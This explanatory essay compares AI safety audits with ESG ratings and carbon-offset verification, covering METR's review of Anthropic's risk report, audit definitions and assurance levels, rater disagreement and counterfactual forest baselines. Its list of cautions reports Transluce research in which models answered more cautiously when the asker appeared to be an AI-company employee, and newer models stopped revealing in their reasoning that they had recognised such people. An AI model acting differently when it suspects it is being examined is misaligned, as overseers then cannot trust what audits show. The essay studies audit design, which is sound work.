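# AI safety auditing: lessons from ESG ratings and carbon-offset verification

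## What ESG ratings, carbon credits and AI safety audits certify

In an AI safety audit, people outside an AI company examine whether its systems and practices are as safe as the company claims or as some standard requires. The companies discussed here are the few that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT series. Much of the information needed to judge these models is confidential, such as how the company trained them or who can stop a release. Customers, governments and the public therefore depend on someone who is allowed to see that information and report back.

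Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed under a White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Private firms have sold this kind of reassurance before. ESG raters score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, mostly for investors. Carbon-offset verifiers check that a project has kept carbon dioxide out of the air, so that others can buy credits for it. Both industries grew large before researchers examined their results closely. Researchers then found that raters disagreed widely about the same companies and that verifiers had approved many credits that represented no real cut in emissions.

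### How a rater scored Tesla

S&P Global, one of the biggest ESG raters, sends companies a long, industry-specific questionnaire every year. If a company does not answer a question, S&P's analysts fill in what they can from public documents. They score each answer, weight the topics by how much they think each one matters in that industry, and lower the result if a scandal breaks. The final score is a single number from 0 to 100, which fund managers and index providers use to choose shares.

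In May 2022 this process removed Tesla from the S&P 500 ESG Index, which leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter of each industry group. Tesla's score had hardly changed since the year before, but other carmakers' scores had improved. S&P cited Tesla's lack of a published low-carbon strategy, claims of racial discrimination at its factory in Fremont, California, and its handling of a federal investigation into crashes involving its driver-assistance system. ExxonMobil stayed in the index, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called ESG a scam.

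S&P's ESG score ranks each company against others in its own industry, on a mixture of topics that S&P chose. It doesn't measure how much a company helps the climate, which is why an oil company could score higher than Tesla, a maker of electric cars. Strictly speaking, S&P gave an opinion about Tesla and certified nothing, and it is hard to name an event that would have proved the opinion wrong.

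Investors want to know some things that nobody can observe, such as working conditions far down a supply chain. *Human Rights and ESG Assessments* (2024), published by NTIA, a US government agency that was looking for models for AI accountability, reports that ESG evaluations usually handle this by assessing process instead of outcomes. A company attests to its best efforts, such as its own supply-chain audits, and gets credit for them. The agency thought AI evaluators might have to do the same where outcomes can't be measured.

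### How a forest becomes a carbon credit

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has avoided or removed. The Kariba project in northern Zimbabwe, which began in 2011, set out to earn credits by protecting about 785,000 hectares from being cleared for farms and firewood. Carbon Green Investments developed the project, and the Swiss firm South Pole sold most of the credits. Verra, the largest registry in the voluntary market, set the rules and issued the credits.

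A forest project under Verra's rules goes through these steps:

1. The project developer writes a project description, using a method that Verra has approved. Its most important number is the baseline, an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project.
2. The project developer hires a verifier, an accredited firm on Verra's list. The verifier reads the documents, visits the site, asks for corrections and reports whether the plan meets the rules. If Verra accepts the report, it registers the project.
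3. Some time later, often after several years, the project developer measures how much forest is still standing and writes a monitoring report. A verifier checks the measurements and confirms a number of tonnes.
4. Verra reviews the paperwork, holds back some credits as insurance against later fires or logging, and issues the rest. A company buys them and sets them against its own emissions.

The verifier certifies both how much forest is standing and a forecast of how much would have been standing without the project. Anyone with satellite images can check the first figure, but nobody can observe the second, and the number of credits depends on the difference between them. At Kariba, the problem was the forecast. By 2023, journalists were reporting that forest loss had been far lower than the baseline predicted, and that October, twelve years after the project started, South Pole withdrew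 from it.

The project developer also picks and pays the verifier. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) calls this a corruption risk and recommends that someone else assign verifiers, for instance by drawing them at random from a qualified pool.

### How METR reviewed a claim about Claude

The closest AI equivalent of the Kariba paperwork is a risk report, in which an AI company argues that its models are safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic published one that covered, among other things, the danger that an AI might take over research and development. A model that could do so might speed up AI progress or weapons research too quickly for anyone to respond. Anthropic claimed that the risk of this kind of catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

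METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, agreed to check the claim. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement to the report, and the team could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two finished versions, one on the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Anthropic could redact sensitive material and, because the arrangement was still a pilot, veto publication. It did neither, and the reviews came out in May.

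METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows unusually clearly what such a check can find. Claude had already reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tooling, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that a respondent who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%.

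Five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026), in the summary of its original review, objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone in these follow-ups, but it had seen only summaries of them.

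METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not establish this. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported Claude automating a dangerous field of research. The summary "outside reviewer agrees risk is very low" would leave out most of what METR found.

Other arrangements differ in funding and access. Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic on a larger assessment. METR took no money for it, only free use of Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). OpenAI signed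 up four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), judged the terms weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Rating, evaluation, verification and audit

People call all of these things audits, which causes confusion, because a reader can conclude much more from some of them than from others.

A rating is a score or rank that lets outsiders compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates AI companies on their safety practices and recommends changes. Its entry on Google DeepMind states that it "remains unclear" which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A rater can learn little more than this from outside the company, while an auditor would ask to see the minutes of the relevant meetings.

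*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the remaining terms most carefully. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For instance, before OpenAI released GPT-5, it had outside teams test how long the model could work by itself, whether it would deceive its overseers and how well it could attack computer systems. An evaluator need not judge whether the results of such tests are acceptable.

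Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. The Kariba verifier did this when it confirmed a number of tonnes, and METR did it when it assessed the claim of "very low".

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. For AI companies, they also require the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. Ratings based only on public documents do not meet this requirement, however careful the rater is, and neither do tests that outsiders run on the public version of a model.

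Brundage and colleagues write that auditing, in the full sense they define, did not exist as of December 2025. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first to reach AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the lowest of the four grades they propose. At AAL-1, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company supplies. At AAL-4, the highest grade, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which they say nobody can yet do. METR's review of Opus 4.6 also looks like AAL-1 work, since METR mostly read what Anthropic sent it.

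A promise to "hire an external auditor" therefore commits a company to little until someone specifies what kind of work the auditor will do. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* found in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) similarly says there are no standards for what evaluators working on the company's premises should see or how they should report.

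### The three markets side by side

| | ESG rating | Carbon-offset verification | AI safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | The company supplies disclosures and answers; the rater forms the overall judgement | The project developer | The AI company, in risk reports and safety policies |
| Who checks it | A rater, such as S&P Global | An accredited verifier, then the registry | An outside group, such as METR or Accenture |
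| Who picks and pays the checker | Investors mostly choose the rater and pay for its scores; some companies pay to have a score | The project developer does both | The AI company picks; it pays some checkers and gives others only access and free model use |
| Who relies on the result | Investors, fund managers, index providers | Companies that buy credits, and their customers | Business customers, governments, insurers, the public |
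| Who bears the harm if it is wrong | Savers whose money goes where they did not intend; workers and neighbours of a badly run company | Everyone exposed to a warmer climate; buyers who paid for nothing | Users, and possibly very many people who never used the product |
| When an error would show | Perhaps never, or after a scandal | Years later, when somebody compares the baseline with what happened | Within weeks for everyday faults; for a catastrophe, perhaps only when it happens |

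### Why compare them, and where the comparison is weak

Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food and product testing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (hiring people to break into one's own computers) and financial auditing. Several of these are old professions with laws, liability and a long record of accidents to draw on. ESG ratings and carbon offsets are a less flattering comparison but in some ways a closer one, because they too developed as largely voluntary markets in which private bodies wrote many of the standards as they went along.

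They also share an underlying problem. Economists call something a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after buying it. The buyer of a carbon credit can't tell from the credit whether the carbon stayed in the forest, and may not much mind, since a worthless credit looks as good in the annual report as a sound one. The people with the most at stake are outside the transaction. A business that licenses an AI model is better placed, because it will notice if the model gives bad advice, but it can't tell whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, and it would suffer little of the harm if it did.

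Encouragingly, NTIA observed that ESG assurance became more standardised once investors demanded clarity and governments began to require or reward better reporting. But several features of AI should make us cautious about applying such lessons to it.

- There are very few AI companies. Researchers could show that ESG raters disagree and that verifiers approve bad credits because they had large numbers of companies and projects to compare. Nobody will have that many AI audits. Each company is also a very large client to lose, and Brundage and colleagues link the failures at Enron and Wirecard to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few big clients.

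- Much of the evidence is secret. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It can matter a lot who sees what. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared two versions of an August report by Anthropic. The public one put the speed-up that AI had brought to the company's research at "not yet" a factor of 2; the private one, which METR read, called it plausible that the factor was above 2.

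- The systems change quickly. A forest is much the same forest a year later. METR's review of Opus 4.6 took about two months, and by the time it came out it had to carry a note that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

- A model may behave differently under examination. Krywko reports work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but with apparent employees of AI companies the models tended to answer more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to catch.

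- The worst harms are rare and severe. An inflated forest baseline adds some tonnes to a global total, and a registry can cancel credits later. With AI, the failures that worry people most might come once or not at all, so a clean record is weak evidence. METR could reasonably lean on months of uneventful public use when the question was whether Claude could already replace researchers, because users would probably have noticed. The same silence would say far less about a failure that needs an unusual trigger, or a determined attacker, to bring it out.

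## Choosing what to measure when raters disagree

Whoever commissions an AI safety audit has to decide first what the auditor will measure. ESG raters have each made that decision themselves since the 1980s, and a company that scores well with one rater can score badly with another. Most of this disagreement arises because raters assess the same topic at the same company differently. Very little of it comes from the weight they give each topic, such as carbon or labour, so agreeing on a set of weights would do little to resolve it.

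### How far ESG raters disagree

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) obtained scores and the underlying indicators from six large raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI). Their comparison covers the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014.

Correlations between pairs of ESG raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Agreement was highest on the environment (0.53 on average), lower on social matters (0.42) and lowest on governance (0.30). The low agreement on governance is a problem for AI audits, because much of what an auditor would examine at an AI company is governance. Krippendorff's alpha, which expresses the reliability of several raters in one number,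 was 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. *ESG Ratings Disagreement and Trading Behaviour* (2025) puts the average correlation in other studies at 0.46, so agreement in this sample was not unusually low.

In an earlier version of the paper, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) found that a fund that bought only companies in the top fifth of all six ratings would have had 15 to choose from, although each rater's top fifth held about 184.

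Credit raters have an easier job than ESG raters. They predict whether a borrower will default, which either happens or doesn't, and they work from accounts that companies have learned over a century to prepare in much the same way. ESG raters have no such outcome to predict, and companies have had wide discretion over what to report.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two ratings of the same company can differ:

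- Scope: the raters cover different topics. One includes lobbying and the other doesn't.
- Measurement: the raters cover the same topic with different indicators. One judges labour practices by staff turnover, the other by the number of labour-related court cases.
- Weight: the raters agree on topics and results but count them differently in the total.

To find out how much each reason contributed, they had to make six incompatible systems comparable, which took four steps:

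1. They sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, taxes and labour practices, and opened a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same thing. Indicators that only one rater used stayed separate.
2. For each company, rater and category, they averaged the indicators into a category score.
3. They estimated the weight each rater gave each category, by looking for the set of weights (none below zero) that best reproduced the published ratings. In symbols, rating ≈ w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …, where each C is a category score and each w its weight. This simple sum reproduced the ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, depending on the rater.
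4. With all six ratings in the same form, they split the differences into the three parts.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

These percentages depend on how the categories are drawn. If Berg and colleagues had treated only identical indicators as comparable, all of the divergence would have counted as scope, because the raters shared none. With very broad categories, two raters who examine different things under "supply chain" appear to measure the same thing differently. The team therefore repeated the analysis with categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, with data from 2017, and with a second way of splitting the divergence, and the pattern held each time. It seems safe to rely on the order of the three causes, but not on the exact percentages.

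### A worked example with two AI raters

Suppose two raters, A and B, score the same AI company out of 100. Both look at security and safeguards against misuse. Rater B also looks at internal deployment, meaning the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems.

| | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | 80 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 |
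| Security | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Internal deployment | not covered | none | 20 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 70 | | 44 | |

The gap is 26 points. To explain it, turn A's rating into B's one change at a time.

- Measurement: replace A's 80 for misuse safeguards with B's 50. The average of 50 and 60 is 55, so the score drops by 15.
- Scope: add internal deployment at 20 and keep the weights equal. The average of 50, 60 and 20 is 43.3, a further drop of 11.7.
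- Weight: switch to B's weights. The score becomes 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 44, a rise of 0.7.

How much of the gap we attribute to measurement or scope depends on which we change first. Measurement looks like the main cause when we change it first. If we add internal deployment first instead, A's score falls from 70 to 53.3, and the change in measurement then lowers it to 43.3, so scope explains 16.7 points and measurement only 10. Neither order is the correct one. An analyst can average the two results, which gives 12.5 points for measurement and 14.2 for scope, but should state the method whether or not they average.

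Scope and weight are also hard to separate. Adding a third topic reduced the weight of the first two, and leaving a topic out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

Weight hardly mattered in the example because B's weights are close to equal. If B had given internal deployment 0.6 and the other topics 0.2 each, the final score would have been 34. Real ESG raters weight topics very differently. The three most important categories for KLD were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay; for Moody's ESG they were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Yet these differences explained only 6% of the divergence in ratings, probably in part because a company that a rater scores well on one topic tends to score well with that rater on others, and reweighting similar scores changes little. But for an AI company with good safeguards everywhere except one place,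 the choice of weights could decide the result.

### Why raters measure the same thing differently

Some of the disagreement is about plain facts. Berg and colleagues found that raters' scores correlated at 0.92 on whether a company belonged to the UN Global Compact, but at only 0.59 on whether the same person was chief executive and chair of the board, though both facts are public. The correlation was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. For responsible marketing, the correlation between KLD and Sustainalytics was −0.5, meaning that companies one rated highly tended to get low scores from the other.

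Raters disagree partly because they use different indicators. One ESG rater might judge gender equality by the share of women on the board, and another by the pay gap among staff. Raters can also credit a company for having a policy or look at how often things go wrong. Similarly, one AI evaluator might count how many harmful requests from a fixed list a model refuses, while another gives skilled people two weeks to try to get round the safeguards. Both could call the result "misuse safeguards", but a model could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

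Combining topics into one score hides some of the disagreement between raters. Their scores for water and energy correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 on average, but their overall environmental scores correlated at 0.53 because some of the disagreements cancel out in the total. An overall score therefore looks more reliable than the findings it combines, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know about a particular safeguard.

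A rater that gives a company a high score in one category is more likely to give it high scores in others, which Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. After they controlled for company and category, the effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest that one cause may be that raters usually assign each analyst a set of companies instead of a topic. An AI audit could avoid this by having the same security specialist examine security at every company.

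Many ESG scores are relative, as Tesla's was, so they also depend on which companies the rater treats as peers. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) attributes 30% of the differences in industry-level ESG scores to the way raters classify industries and build peer groups. The effect is strongest for private companies and those with complex ownership, because they disclose little and raters rely on industry benchmarks instead. There are so few AI companies that a relative score would be hard to interpret, since one company's position could improve because a rival had got worse.

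### The case for letting raters disagree

In *The Market for ESG Ratings*, Azarmsa and Shapiro (2026) dispute the assumption that disagreement between raters is a defect. In their model, an investor is deciding whether to fund a project and cares about two unrelated topics, such as pollution and working conditions. Two raters each choose how to divide their effort between the topics. If each concentrates on a different topic, the investor gets two fairly precise answers. If both cover both topics, they repeat some of each other's work, and the investor learns less overall. The specialists' ratings correlate least because they measure different things, so the arrangement that gives the investor the most information also produces the most disagreement.

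Competition can push raters away from specialising. Suppose the investor will fund a project only after good news on both pollution and working conditions. A pollution rating is then worth nothing without a rating on working conditions, and a rater who sells only one of them has little bargaining power. Both raters therefore cover both topics, which makes each rater's product useful by itself. In the model, this happens when investors care a lot about ESG performance, which is when they would benefit most from better information. Greenwashing adds to the pressure to generalise, because investors who distrust company disclosures want reassurance on several topics before they commit.

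People who rely on AI audits resemble this demanding investor, because good security does little to reassure them if the AI system will help a stranger build a weapon. If the investor model also applies to AI audits, auditors who compete for such clients will tend to offer broad reviews, and a government that wants in-depth reviews will have to commission specialists.

It is less clear how much of the real disagreement among ESG raters is useful. Azarmsa and Shapiro say that the 38% of it that Berg and colleagues attribute to scope could reflect specialisation. But most ESG raters are generalists, and some of their differences in scope look more like historical accidents. Refinitiv, for instance, counted income growth and capital spending, which no other rater in the sample did. A difference in scope helps users only if they can see it, and a single number conceals it. The model leaves out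 this problem by assuming that raters report each topic separately. It also assumes that they tell the truth, which leaves out the business ties between raters and companies.

The two camps are fairly close on regulation. Azarmsa and Shapiro favour transparency about what a rating measures and how, but warn that rules pushing raters towards common scopes, methods or data could make ratings more correlated while reducing the variety of information they provide. Berg and colleagues recommend harmonised company disclosure and a shared taxonomy, so that raters start from better data and users can compare the results. Berg (2025), in a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, adds that regulating the interpretation of ESG data may hinder innovation, which is an argument against an official rating.

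Some evidence suggests that raters can come to agree more without anyone forcing them. Chen, Dube and Froymovich studied what happened when Sustainalytics entered the market in 2010. Disagreement among the existing raters fell where their coverage overlapped. It fell even on measures that Sustainalytics didn't cover, which suggests they weren't just copying the newcomer. The effect was stronger for companies with more disclosures, which take more effort to rate. One plausible explanation is that competition made the raters work harder.

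### Where the public grades of AI companies differ

Several groups now publish comparisons of AI companies, and they have chosen very different things to measure.

The Future of Life Institute measures the widest range of topics. Its July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from current harms to plans for keeping control of future systems. Seven outside experts do the grading, weighting the indicators within each domain as they see fit. The institute then averages the domain scores into an overall grade.

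SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, examines only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is narrower still, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency alone. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also mentions UC Berkeley's April 2026 assessment of four companies, and sensibly notes that no grade in the AI Safety Index certifies how a model will behave in a particular deployment.

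The Future of Life Institute's grades and SaferAI's overlap the most. The December 2025 grades in the table come from the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| | Institute: overall, July 2026 | Institute: safety frameworks, July 2026 | Institute: safety frameworks, December 2025 | SaferAI: safety frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | 34% |
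| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D+ | 16% |

The raters all place Anthropic first or close to it, but they disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher, while the institute scores Google DeepMind clearly higher. Google DeepMind also led on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, with 20% to Meta's 5%.

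Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. Unlike SaferAI, other raters give credit for safety research and for companies' reports on individual models. SaferAI's own history gives this explanation some support. Its first edition, in October 2024, considered all public documents, and Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta. SaferAI then narrowed its scope to the frameworks, and Meta moved ahead. This change could explain part of the reversal, though Meta's framework may well have improved in the meantime.

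Differences in scope don't explain all of the disagreement. The institute gives safety frameworks a separate grade, under the same four headings that SaferAI uses: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. In December 2025 it gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade, C+. That month, SaferAI scored OpenAI higher than Google DeepMind on all four headings (32% against 22%, 28% against 21%, 38% against 27%, and 35% against 12%), so no reweighting of those scores could make the two companies equal. The institute also put Google DeepMind a full letter grade above Meta, while SaferAI scored them almost equally. The raters seem to have read much the same documents on the same topics and judged them differently, which is measurement divergence. Because they have only five companies in common and one of them uses letter grades, nobody can calculate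 what percentage of the disagreement comes from measurement.

One cause is fairly easy to identify. SaferAI marks companies down for discretionary wording such as "may consider", and Google DeepMind's framework relies on it more than Meta's. The institute's experts are free to overlook such wording or to punish it. SaferAI also scores whether a commitment exists, without judging whether it is a good one, and takes companies at their word. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A rater who scores promises and one who scores conduct will disagree about a company like that however carefully both of them work. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking, and discloses this.)

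Raters can also use similar headings for different things. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored OpenAI at 32% and Google DeepMind at 13% for sharing information about risks, while that month's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave both companies a B for information sharing. Stein-Perlman's category covered incidents, risks and capabilities. The institute's category, at least as it now defines it, also includes the instructions a company builds into its chatbot and the company's position on regulation.

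The single grades don't show how small a change was or how reviewers weighed the evidence. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary of 2.3. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the same period, although the company had withdrawn its commitment to pause unilaterally and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have given more weight to the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 of its scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can at least see why SaferAI gave it.

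Raters must also decide how to score a company that has published nothing. Future of Life Institute reviewers split over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, whose whistleblowing arrangements are largely unknown. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported retaliation. Berg and colleagues faced a similar choice in their regressions and treated missing data as poor performance. That may be a fair way to encourage disclosure, but it marks companies down when their actual performance is unknown.

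### What this means for an audit's design

The person designing an audit should ask for separate findings and avoid combining them. In the invented example, readers can't tell from an overall score of 44 that internal deployment scored 20, or from a 70 that it was left out. According to Azarmsa and Shapiro, large ESG investors already buy several ratings and prefer the category data to the total. If a regulator needs a yes or a no, it can set a minimum for each item, so that excellent security can't make up for a model that anyone can prompt into helping with an attack. The auditor should also report "no evidence" separately from "evidence of failure", because an AAL-1 audit will lack evidence on many items.

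Each finding then needs a fixed definition and, where possible, a unit. AI companies haven't supplied these. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because the companies tend to use words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The researchers suggest measuring economic damage for cyberattacks and the number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons. METR had a similar problem with the answer "unlikely" in Anthropic's staff survey. A score like "Security: 60" is just as vague. A finding like "Five outside specialists had four weeks and failed to copy the model" is better because a second team could try to repeat it.

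Definitions also have to specify which model is covered, with which safeguards, and at what stage. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An audit that begins at public release would miss that period, however good its tests were. The standard should also be absolute, so that a developer can't pass just by being slightly better than a careless competitor.

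A designer can fix the question, let auditors choose how to answer it, and require them to describe their method in enough detail for others to criticise. Prescribing the tests as well would be a mistake, because auditors who all run the same tests will all miss the same problems, and companies will learn what the tests contain. Berg and colleagues worry about a similar problem with executives' pay, where a chief executive whose bonus depends on one ESG rating may "hit the target" and "miss the point". Letting auditors choose their methods does make results harder to compare, and for simple facts, such as whether a named person has the authority to stop a release, a common procedure is probably worth having.

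Two auditors should measure some of the same items without seeing each other's results. In Azarmsa and Shapiro's model, duplication mostly wastes effort, but that model assumes truthful raters, and nobody yet knows how accurate AI auditors are. There are so few AI companies that enough overlap won't arise by chance, so someone has to plan it. Repeating everything would be expensive and use up scarce specialists, so it makes sense to repeat only a few items where a mistake would do the most harm. When the results differ, the auditors should publish both and explain the difference. For example, if they score misuse safeguards at 80 and 50, they should report those scores rather than an average of 65, which neither of them found.

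## Testing claims that depend on what would have happened otherwise

Auditors who disagree about a safeguard can test it again, but they can't retest a claim that compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Kariba's credits rested on such a claim. An AI company also makes one when it reports that its model adds little danger or that a safeguard has prevented misuse.

Carbon markets have traded on such claims for decades, and researchers have since gone back and checked a good many of them.

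### Additionality, baselines, leakage and permanence

Whether a credit is sound depends on the following:

- Additionality: the emission cut would not have happened without the money from selling credits. A landowner who never meant to fell any trees can't cut emissions by promising to leave them alone.
- Baseline: the estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.
- Leakage: emissions that the project pushes somewhere else, as when a timber company that can't log one forest logs the next one.
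- Permanence: the carbon stays out of the air. A fire ten years later can undo the whole saving.

For a single year, the calculation is:

credits = baseline emissions − observed emissions − leakage

The credit calculation has no separate term for additionality. If a project changed nothing, its true baseline equals its observed emissions, so it should earn no credits. The calculation also leaves out permanence because that concerns later years, which the registry's insurance credits are meant to cover.

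Project developers often estimate leakage at close to zero. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of the research on offsets, reports that estimates of how much logging moves elsewhere through the timber market are typically above 70%. Yet of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, 29 claimed no leakage and another 28 deducted a median of 6%.

### A worked forest example

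Suppose a project protects 10,000 hectares of forest, and clearing one hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The developer forecasts that 2% of the forest would disappear each year without the project. Satellite images show that the project's forest lost 0.4%, while comparable unprotected forest nearby lost 0.5%. The project causes no additional clearing elsewhere (leakage).

| | Loss in a year | Hectares | Tonnes of carbon dioxide |
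|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed baseline | 2% | 200 | 100,000 |
| Comparable unprotected forest | 0.5% | 50 | 25,000 |
| Project forest | 0.4% | 40 | 20,000 |

The project claims 100,000 − 20,000 = 80,000 credits. Based on the comparable forest, it should get only 25,000 − 20,000 = 5,000. It therefore gets 16 times as many credits as it should, even though the verifier measured the project's forest correctly.

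More careful measurement would hardly help, because almost all of the error is in the forecast. If the verifier remeasured and found that 44 hectares had been lost instead of 40, the claim would drop only from 80,000 credits to 78,000.

The correct number of credits is also hard to determine, because nobody can know to a tenth of a percentage point how much of a forest would have been lost. If the comparable forest had lost 0.4%, the project would deserve no credits, and if it had lost 0.6%, the project would deserve 10,000. But every figure in that range is far below the 80,000 claimed, so an auditor could reject the claim without knowing the correct number.

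### What researchers found when they rebuilt the baselines

The usual way to check a baseline afterwards is to look at similar places that had no project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023, preprint) did this for 27 forest projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, all certified under Verra's rules. For each site, West and colleagues combined unprotected areas under similar pressure into a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture whose forest loss had followed the site's own in the years before the project. If the mixture tracked the site well beforehand, its later losses are a reasonable guess at what the site would have lost without the project. They dropped five of 31 sites because the match was poor.

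Only six of the remaining 26 sites showed some evidence of having saved forest. For the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers' baselines would have allowed up to 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls justified 5.5 million, or about 6% of that total.

The estimated saving depends on which control areas are used. In Peru, where the projects did best, the average estimate was 686 hectares a year with one set of control areas and 1,269 with another. The projects' own baselines had forecast average losses of 3,661 hectares a year. Verra considers the study discredited and cites its own technical review, which found serious flaws in the method.

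A second team, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, used a different method and got a less pessimistic result. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, compared the two teams' estimates for the 26 projects both had analysed. West's work implied that 10.5% of the credits were real, and Guizar-Coutiño's implied 18.5%. Their estimates for individual projects had a correlation of only 0.4, lower than the average for pairs of ESG raters. Outsiders who rebuild a baseline therefore also disagree, and a buyer should be wary of either team's verdict on a single project. But both teams found that most of the credits did not represent real reductions, which is difficult to explain by a flaw in one team's method.

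Probst and colleagues also looked beyond forests. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which covered about a fifth of all credits ever issued, and estimated that 812 million of 972 million credits did not represent real cuts. The share of real credits varied a lot by type of project:

- 68% for destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas
- 25% for avoided deforestation
- 16% for destroying SF₆, another industrial gas
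- 11% for efficient cookstoves
- no statistically significant cut for Chinese wind farms or for changes in how American owners manage their forests

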